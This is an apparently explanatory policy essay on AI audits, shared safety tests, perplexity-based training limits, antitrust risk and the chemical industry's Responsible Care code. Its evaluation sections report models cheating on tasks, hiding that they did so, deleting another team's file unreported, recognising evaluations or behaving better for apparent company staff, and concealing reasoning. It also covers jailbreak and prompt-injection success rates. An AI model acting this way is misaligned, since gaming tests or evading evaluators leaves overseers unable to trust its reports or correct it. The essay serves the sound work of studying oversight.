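No federal law requires these audits, but legislators and companies have drafted several that might. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, puts independent verification in the same subtitle as transparency and whistleblower protection. OpenAI supports another bill, the FRONTIER Act.

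Anthropic circulated its own confidential bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

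The test of imminent risk is very hard to meet. An evaluator might find that a model gives excellent help with biological weapons, but nobody could show that a particular person was about to use it for an attack. A judge who took the word "imminent" seriously might have to allow the release. Anthropic could reply that a lower bar would let officials block models for political reasons. That is a fair worry, but letting companies appeal to a court after the government acts would also protect them against it.

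In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, outlining a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that is enough time for a limited audit but probably not a thorough one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

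Neither the Illinois law nor the accord gives the government power to block a dangerous model. On licensing, Anthropic's bill is closer to the Illinois law, which requires only demonstrated competence, than to what Virginia is considering.

Under the federal proposals, Congress could override Illinois's audit requirement before 2028, in which case no company would ever have had an audit under it. The state's emergency management agency can designate federal rules that a developer may follow instead of the state's, but only if they are about as strict on incident reporting and also require independent audits. This sensibly addresses the complaint, which Levi and colleagues mention, that developers face a growing patchwork of state laws. It would not help if Congress simply cancelled the state rules.

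### Who controls the auditor

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, broadly favours assessment by outsiders. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than internal reviewers. But its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Checking for these three failures is a reasonable test of an assessment system.

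Both schemes cover the sources of risk fairly well. A company's framework under the Illinois law must address risks from models it uses only internally, and the accord's controls apply during training. Both should therefore apply to unreleased models like those that attacked Hugging Face.

Both the Illinois law and the White House accord do badly on the harms that affect most people. Illinois shares California's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, and the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Bad medical advice from a chatbot falls outside the Illinois audit, and possibly outside the accord too. The narrow scope can be defended, because a first audit law is easier to carry out if it covers less, and customers already punish some ordinary failures. But a company could pass its audit and still be harming many people.

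The third danger, of protecting companies more than the public, depends mostly on who selects, pays and checks the auditor. In both schemes the developer selects and pays the auditor. To check the auditor's work, Illinois relies on readers of the redacted report and on an attorney general who may see no more than they do. The accord relies on the board committee, whose members are also directors of the company.

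The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a central body accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either evaluate themselves or choose the vendor. This resembles the central pool that paid auditors in Gujarat, and it addresses the conflict of interest more directly than the other proposals do. California's registry could become a first step towards it if the state later assigned registered auditors to developers, but none of the laws signed so far does this.

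Amodei proposed a different form of independent evaluation in September. Evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and they could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that this was naive. An auditor who has a desk and a badge and is invited to Friday drinks soon finds it hard to criticise people who have become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more useful than none. An auditor who spends a year among the staff will learn more, but will probably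 also be more forgiving. A public body could assign evaluators to companies for fixed terms and rotate them between companies. This would lose some of the knowledge, but it seems a better compromise than keeping evaluators out.

### Are there enough auditors?

Chiodo argues that auditors cannot audit a developer's role unless someone on the audit team has matching expertise. Few people have such expertise in frontier AI, and many of them already work for the companies that develop it.

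Other kinds of AI auditor are more common. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. But most AI assurance has little to do with frontier models. A firm that checks a bank's lending software for bias has useful experience with records, sampling and difficult clients, but probably doesn't know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Desai suggests combining technical evaluators with people trained in ordinary assurance. This seems right for a compliance check, since much of that work is comparing promises with records.

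Funding for auditors may be as scarce as expertise. If all six signatories each bought a limited audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, they would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million in total. Split among several auditors, that would pay for only a handful of experts at each. Auditors would need other income, and the easiest customers to find are the same AI companies, which might pay for advice on passing the next audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are already small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

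Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that demand for auditors has to come first, because people don't train for a profession that has no clients. That argument supports the Illinois timetable, since the state announced its requirement about 18 months before it begins. It is a poor defense of the accord's timetable, which gave companies three months from the signing and only four weeks from the meeting that set the date. With so little time, companies will most likely hire auditors they already know.

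### What audits cost smaller developers

Mandatory audits could also protect the largest companies by making it more expensive to compete with them. Desai warns that assessments that smaller developers can't afford would leave gaps across the market.

The Illinois threshold makes this objection rather weak for now. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a limited audit at $600,000 would cost 0.12 percent of revenue, and a $5 million annual audit, at the level where auditors can examine anything, would cost 1 percent. Staff time would add to both figures, but a developer that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford either audit.

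The revenue threshold creates a different problem. A well-funded start-up with no large affiliate could train a highly capable model before it sold anything, and it would not need an audit. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can pay for an audit, but a poor measure of how dangerous the company is. With a central fund, such companies could be audited without paying the full price.

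### When a clean report misleads

The most serious objection is that people will trust a company more than its audit justifies. A compliance audit can find that a company kept every promise in a weak framework, and customers who hear that it "passed its safety audit" may then become less careful. A partial example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology says the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

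Auditors also depend on tests that models may recognise. Krywko describes August research in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Some older models' reasoning showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. An evaluator with a company account might therefore see a slightly better-behaved model than the public does.

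Chiodo's remedy is to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced, because a sample of ordinary use cannot reveal a problem that has not happened yet. Both are probably right. Ordinary use is good evidence of whether the safeguards are running, but deliberate tests are still needed to find out what unusual users could get a model to do.

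The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI auditing, compares future AI auditors to accounting firms, whose reputations depend on every audit they sign. It cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. With AI, a bad audit might also be discovered only after a disaster.

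The best argument for audits is that without them the public has to take the companies' word. METR found real faults in Anthropic's risk reports even though it depended on Anthropic for access. An Illinois auditor would look at records that METR never examined. The act also requires the audit report to describe its methods and the kind of information the auditor saw, so a careful reader can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. But most customers will not read the report that closely and will read the companies' summaries instead.

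### What has changed at the companies

Six companies have signed the accord and agreed to a timetable, and two of the leading ones are asking Congress for legislation. These are real changes in their public position. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and xAI now says it will let an outsider assess its controls.

It is harder to find evidence that either scheme has changed how any of the companies tests or guards its models. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine how they use AI agents months before they signed the accord. The Illinois act is not yet in force, and the larger companies it covers already had frameworks.

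The companies' choice of auditors will be the first real evidence about their conduct. A company that names its auditor, publishes the terms of the contract and includes unreleased models in the audit would be doing more than the accord asks, and its rivals would find it awkward to do less. A company could also keep its promise by hiring an auditor it doesn't name and showing the report only to its board, but outsiders would then be unable to tell whether its models are any safer.

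## Shared tests: how developers' safety results could be compared

Even a strict auditor can't tell customers which of two models is safer if the developers ran different tests. A shared standard could solve this, but it has to cover much more than the test questions.

### What two tests must have in common

Two developers' results are comparable only if these five things are the same:

- The tasks, including their exact wording.
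- The effort spent drawing out the model's ability, such as the number of attempts, the time limit and the software tools.
- The safeguards switched on during the test.
- The threshold, meaning the score at which a developer has to treat the model as dangerous.
- The reporting format, such as whether the developer publishes an average or the worst result.

Suppose two companies test the same model for hacking ability, and both call a model unsafe if it solves more than 25 percent of the tasks. On each attempt with its safeguards off, the model has a 20 percent chance of solving a basic task and a 2 percent chance of solving a hard one. If a company allows ten attempts at each task, one success counts as solving it.

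| Test | Tasks solved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tasks, one attempt each, safeguards off | 20% | Safe |
| Basic tasks, ten attempts each, safeguards off | 89% | Unsafe |
| Hard tasks, ten attempts each, safeguards off | 18% | Safe |
| Basic tasks, ten attempts each, with a filter that blocks nine tasks in ten | 9% | Safe |

The 89 percent is the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds when each has a 20 percent chance of success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both companies would be telling the truth if one published the second row and the other published any of the other rows.

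Developers could also run identical tests and disagree about whether a model is safe. If it solves 20 percent of the dangerous tasks, a developer with a limit of 25 percent would call it safe, but one with a limit of 10 percent would not. That 20 percent could also be an average across four equal categories, with the model solving 80 percent of the tasks in one, such as stealing passwords, and none in the other three.

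Tests with safeguards on and off measure different things, so a good standard would require both. The effort testers put into getting the best performance from a model is harder to standardise. If every model gets the same tools, the test favours models that work well with those tools. But if developers choose their own tools, a company that wants a low score for hacking can try less hard. Having one outside team test every model with the same budget seems the best compromise.

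Small changes in wording can also reverse a result. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that he was evaluating its ability to play chess. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added that its "own ability" meant its own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts. Five is a small sample, but chance can hardly explain so large a difference. Two evaluators using slightly different prompts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model cheats at chess.

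### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to test many developers' models in the same way. The company writes the tests, runs new models on them and publishes the results. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes it will inspire a race to the top, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

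One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

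Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
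| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models that scored 4.1 percent is smaller than that. Faisal gives the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The test is therefore a poor basis for a customer's choice between the top few models, but it gives good reason to worry about the bottom two.

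The ranking changes on a test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3 percent chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 percent. Google can truthfully advertise its result here, and OpenAI can do the same with its result on cheating.

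The risk also depends on the number of attempts. Gray Swan reports a 2.9 percent chance that one attempt will get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 15 times would have a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the single-attempt figure understates the risk from repeated attempts.

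Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee, and OpenAI's models ranked best on cheating. Nothing suggests that his role affected the results, but the connection is close enough that somebody else should repeat the test. Gray Swan publishes its data but keeps the test questions private, so outsiders can check its calculations but can't easily rerun its scenarios.

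Other tests of cheating give very different impressions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a British government test in July cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts at a hacking benchmark, and cited an American government study that found it in 0.3 percent of logs. The last two figures are shares of different things, successful attempts and logs, and most of the logs may record failed attempts.

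Results are hard to compare partly because someone has to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that evaluators usually rely on people or other language models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can automatically detect when a model takes one. This makes results easier to compare, but the software can't detect other shortcuts.

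It is too early to say whether developers will respond to the tracker. TechCrunch asked six companies for comment, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but its report contains no replies. Nvidia, despite its poor result on prompt injection, is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks. Some newer models cheat less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, compared with 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic released both models before the tracker came out, so the tracker can't have caused the improvement. Pressure from customers who dislike agents that delete their files may have caused it instead.

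### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

The tracker measures how models behave. OpenAI has proposed a shared measure of how capable models are, which developers would use to decide when to pause.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If it gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely tokens. If the probability is one half, its perplexity is 2. Lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss.

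*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and not cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone could be a successor to the tools now used to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published eight days later, argues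 more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Perplexity has advantages as a common measure because it is a single number and doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which dangerous ability to test for. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says perplexity has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

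### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

It misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, developers use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as solving problems and writing code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general index of ability:

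| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The problem extends beyond a few models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

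Developers could also cheat. Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit they would want them to seem less capable than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any word containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model themselves to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

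Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

The two companies' numbers aren't comparable yet either. Suppose a model's predictions for a page of text have a total loss of 1,200. If the company's software divides the page into 1,200 tokens, the loss per token is 1.0. If it divides the page into 1,500, the loss per token is 0.8, although the model is no better. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Anthropic therefore has some reason to dislike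 a crude version of the proposal. The problem is fairly easy to fix by giving every company the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a common dataset fairly easily.

Kaplan's figures are very strong evidence against limiting perplexity alone. But Pachocki did not propose that, and Kaplan does not reject coordination. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants three other measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it evades safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing AI's share of AI research, along with figures on the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. These measures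 track the danger more closely than perplexity does, but they depend more on judgement, so companies would have more to disagree about.

Larsen and colleagues favour even the simple version of OpenAI's proposal, as long as a reasonable third party decides whether companies have complied. Pachocki doesn't say who the third party would be. Larsen and colleagues worry that companies would keep inventing better training methods while they waited, and would advance very quickly once somebody lifted or broke the limit.

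The exchange is a rare, clear case of one developer matching another's disclosure. Companies almost never publish these figures. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow OpenAI, and four days later Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". But both companies disclosed information about capability, which can make a race worse. Pachocki concedes that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The figures show rapid improvement in 2026, which could persuade a rival to hurry.

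No company has yet adopted a limit based on perplexity. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about AI improving itself, but it did so on its own, not under a shared standard.

### How shared tests wear out

A good common test can stop being useful after a few years, partly because everyone uses it. SWE-bench Verified was long the usual way to compare models' programming ability. It contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code changes pass the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore score too high because it remembered solutions or too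 low because the tests were faulty.

Gray Swan keeps its questions private to avoid the first problem. This makes the second harder to find, because fewer people can check the questions for mistakes. A standards body could show the questions to several independent auditors and publish old questions when it replaces them.

Even if the questions stay secret, developers can train for the score. Suppose a company writes thousands of practice scenarios like Gray Swan's. Its model might learn to be honest in general or only to leave other people's files alone, and its score could improve equally in either case. The company deserves credit only if the improvement also appears in new scenarios of a different kind, so the evaluator has to keep writing them.

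Models can also raise their scores by cheating. In the hacking benchmark that Kouremetis studied, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. A developer that checked for cheating would publish a much lower score than a rival that didn't, even if their models were equally good.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. Suppose one model cheats on 20 percent of real tasks, but recognises half of its tests and doesn't cheat on those, so it scores 10 percent. Another cheats on 12 percent of real tasks and never recognises a test, so it scores 12 percent. The test ranks them in the wrong order, and rewards the developer whose model is better at spotting tests.

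In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AISI reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently as a result. But only about four in 100 such tests would show how the model behaves when it gives no sign of suspicion, far too few for a useful comparison.

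A lower figure for another company's model would not necessarily be better. AISI also found that models are getting better at solving hard problems without visible reasoning and at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. A model could suspect it is being tested without writing that down. A shared standard should require developers to report how often a model mentions being tested, but it should not treat a low number as a good result. It should also require test results to be compared with samples of ordinary use. Pachocki expects this problem to grow as perplexity falls.

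Thresholds also become outdated. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold used by California and Illinois. If this figure includes all stages of training, California's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to most of these models. Better training methods have made the threshold less useful within a year of California's law taking effect.

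### Who is writing common standards

Three bodies are doing much of this work in the United States, and each covers a different part of the problem.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has published early best practices for safety evaluations, a classification of biological tests and a report on how to assess frontier models' abilities. The main users are its members, who know the models best. But the guidance is voluntary, and a company that helps write a test has a reason to prefer one it can pass. The forum's publications are more useful for agreeing on terms and methods than for ranking companies.

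The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide to automated benchmark testing in January 2026. It also tests models, and in 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on the same benchmarks. Having one team run every model removes many of the differences in the hacking example. No law requires developers to follow CAISI's guide, so CAISI is the main user of its own methods. It also has a conflict of interest when it compares foreign models with American ones, because the US government wants American companies to win. It should therefore publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

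The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 conditions are mainly for evaluators and the companies that invite them. They could help a reader decide whether to trust an evaluator. They don't make scores comparable, because two evaluators could follow them and still use different tasks.

None of these bodies has produced a common test, with a fixed budget and threshold, that every frontier developer must take. The European Union has gone further towards common rules with its code of practice. In the United States, according to Mowshowitz, Altman suggested that a discussion of perplexity could contribute to the standards work promised in the White House accord.

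### Why competition law may get in the way

Rivals who meet to agree on standards take a legal risk. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition, so most standards are legal. But companies can misuse standards to keep out a rival or avoid competing with each other.

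Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was harmful. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it defended an agreement with competitors to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous.

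A European case is even closer to safety. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They and Daimler had legally held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, but had also agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

These cases suggest that agreeing on a test is legally much safer than agreeing on a limit. If every developer runs the same hacking test, customers get better information and each company can still build what it likes. But if developers all agree not to train a model below a log-perplexity of 0.70, they are holding back a better product, and a court might see that as a cartel. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as one that companies could adopt "individually". This would reduce the risk, because cartel law applies only to agreements, but a court could still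 infer an agreement if the companies had chosen the number together in private.

Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by writing tests through an independent standards body that is open to small developers and publishes its procedures. A 2004 American law protects such bodies from triple damages, but not the companies that take part. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would reassure them but wouldn't stop a private lawsuit. The president's support for the White House accord doesn't give them immunity either.

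Congress could grant a narrow antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. This would probably be enough for tests and incident reports. It would be better for a public body to set any limit on training, because companies that obey a law are not forming a cartel, and American antitrust law generally lets them lobby together for such a law. Either way, the rule should leave each company free to take more care than it requires, which the carmakers had agreed not to do.

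## A shared code without enforcement: the chemical industry's Responsible Care

American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, one of the best-known industry codes, in October 1989 through their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council). The code began without penalties, partly because of antitrust law.

Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care because the public had stopped trusting them. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the company later had a leak at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, reports that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between one chemical company and another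 unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a competitor's accident could damage the reputation of a company that ran its own plants safely.

The industry also expected stricter regulation and hoped to prevent it. Responsible Care had started in Canada, and the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

### Ten principles and no penalties

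Every member of the American association had to adopt Responsible Care. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, emergency planning, and dealings with suppliers and customers. The codes specified what companies had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

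Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association said it would expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled anyone. Its approach, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", relied on embarrassment at meetings and offers of help to companies that were falling behind.

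This arrangement gives each company a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 3 units, as in the payoff example at the start, and earns 5 in goodwill. If outsiders can tell companies apart, the careful company gets the whole 5 and gains 2. If they can't, all ten members of the association share the 5, so the careful company gets only 0.5 and loses 2.5. When everyone takes care, each company still gains 2. But a company that quietly stops gains 4.5, because it shares the goodwill that the other nine earn and spends nothing on the safeguard.

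King and Lenox describe such a code as a possible "smoke screen", because it makes companies look more alike than they are. After an accident, a member can also cite the code as evidence that it was following accepted practice. Dirtier companies are more likely to need this protection, so they may have had more reason to join.

That makes the code hard to evaluate. If members pollute more than other companies, joining may have made them careless, or they may have already been polluting more before they joined.

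### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data cover 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the association in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the members owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant would pollute, given its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that released more than expected got a positive score. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

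Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox tried to account for this in their main model, which compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members while adjusting for their starting scores, size, branch of industry and how well known they were. Members improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8.

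The other model compared each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between the companies that joined and those that did not. The estimated harm was somewhat larger, at 0.070 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only the few companies that joined or left during the period contributed to this estimate. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the code made members worse. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster than other companies.

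Even that comparison of members with non-members could understate the code's benefits. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the code contributed to non-members' cuts, which the comparison counts against it.

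In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt more directly with the problem that dirtier companies tended to join. They looked for factors that would push a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway, and membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. But the New Jersey pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana. If plants whose owners face such pressure elsewhere pollute more or less than similar plants, membership is the likely reason.

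This fails if Dow develops cleaner equipment for New Jersey and also installs it in Louisiana. But the resulting error would make membership look better than it was, so it can't easily explain a finding that membership increased pollution.

The final version of their study, published in 2013, estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with statistically similar plants outside the programme. The study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

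The exact figure is less certain than its precision suggests. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no clear effect on pollution per employee, with a main estimate ranging from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The draft's results also depended heavily on correcting for which firms chose to join. Members polluted about 20 percent more per employee than non-members before that correction and 3 to 5 percent more after it.

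The two pairs of researchers therefore disagree about whether membership did harm. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that King and Lenox's main model does not correct for self-selection, and that the other model relies on poor data about changes in output. For example, a plant whose production fell by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Still, none of these results suggests that the code made members cut pollution faster than comparable companies.

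The draft also reports that membership had its worst effect at plants that had been fairly clean, while some of the dirtiest plants improved. This complicates the idea that the code mainly sheltered the worst polluters. A shared reputation may have let the cleaner plants relax, even as meetings and shared advice helped a few of the dirtier ones.

### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and again corrected for companies' reasons for joining. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods showed a benefit,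 but its size is quite uncertain.

The findings on accidents and pollution could both be right, because a plant can have fewer explosions and still release more waste on an ordinary day. A likely explanation is that a serious accident harms the company itself by destroying equipment, stopping production or killing workers. Managers would want to prevent that anyway, and the code gave them useful advice on how to do it. Much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, so advice alone gives a company less reason to spend money on reducing it.

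### What certification changed

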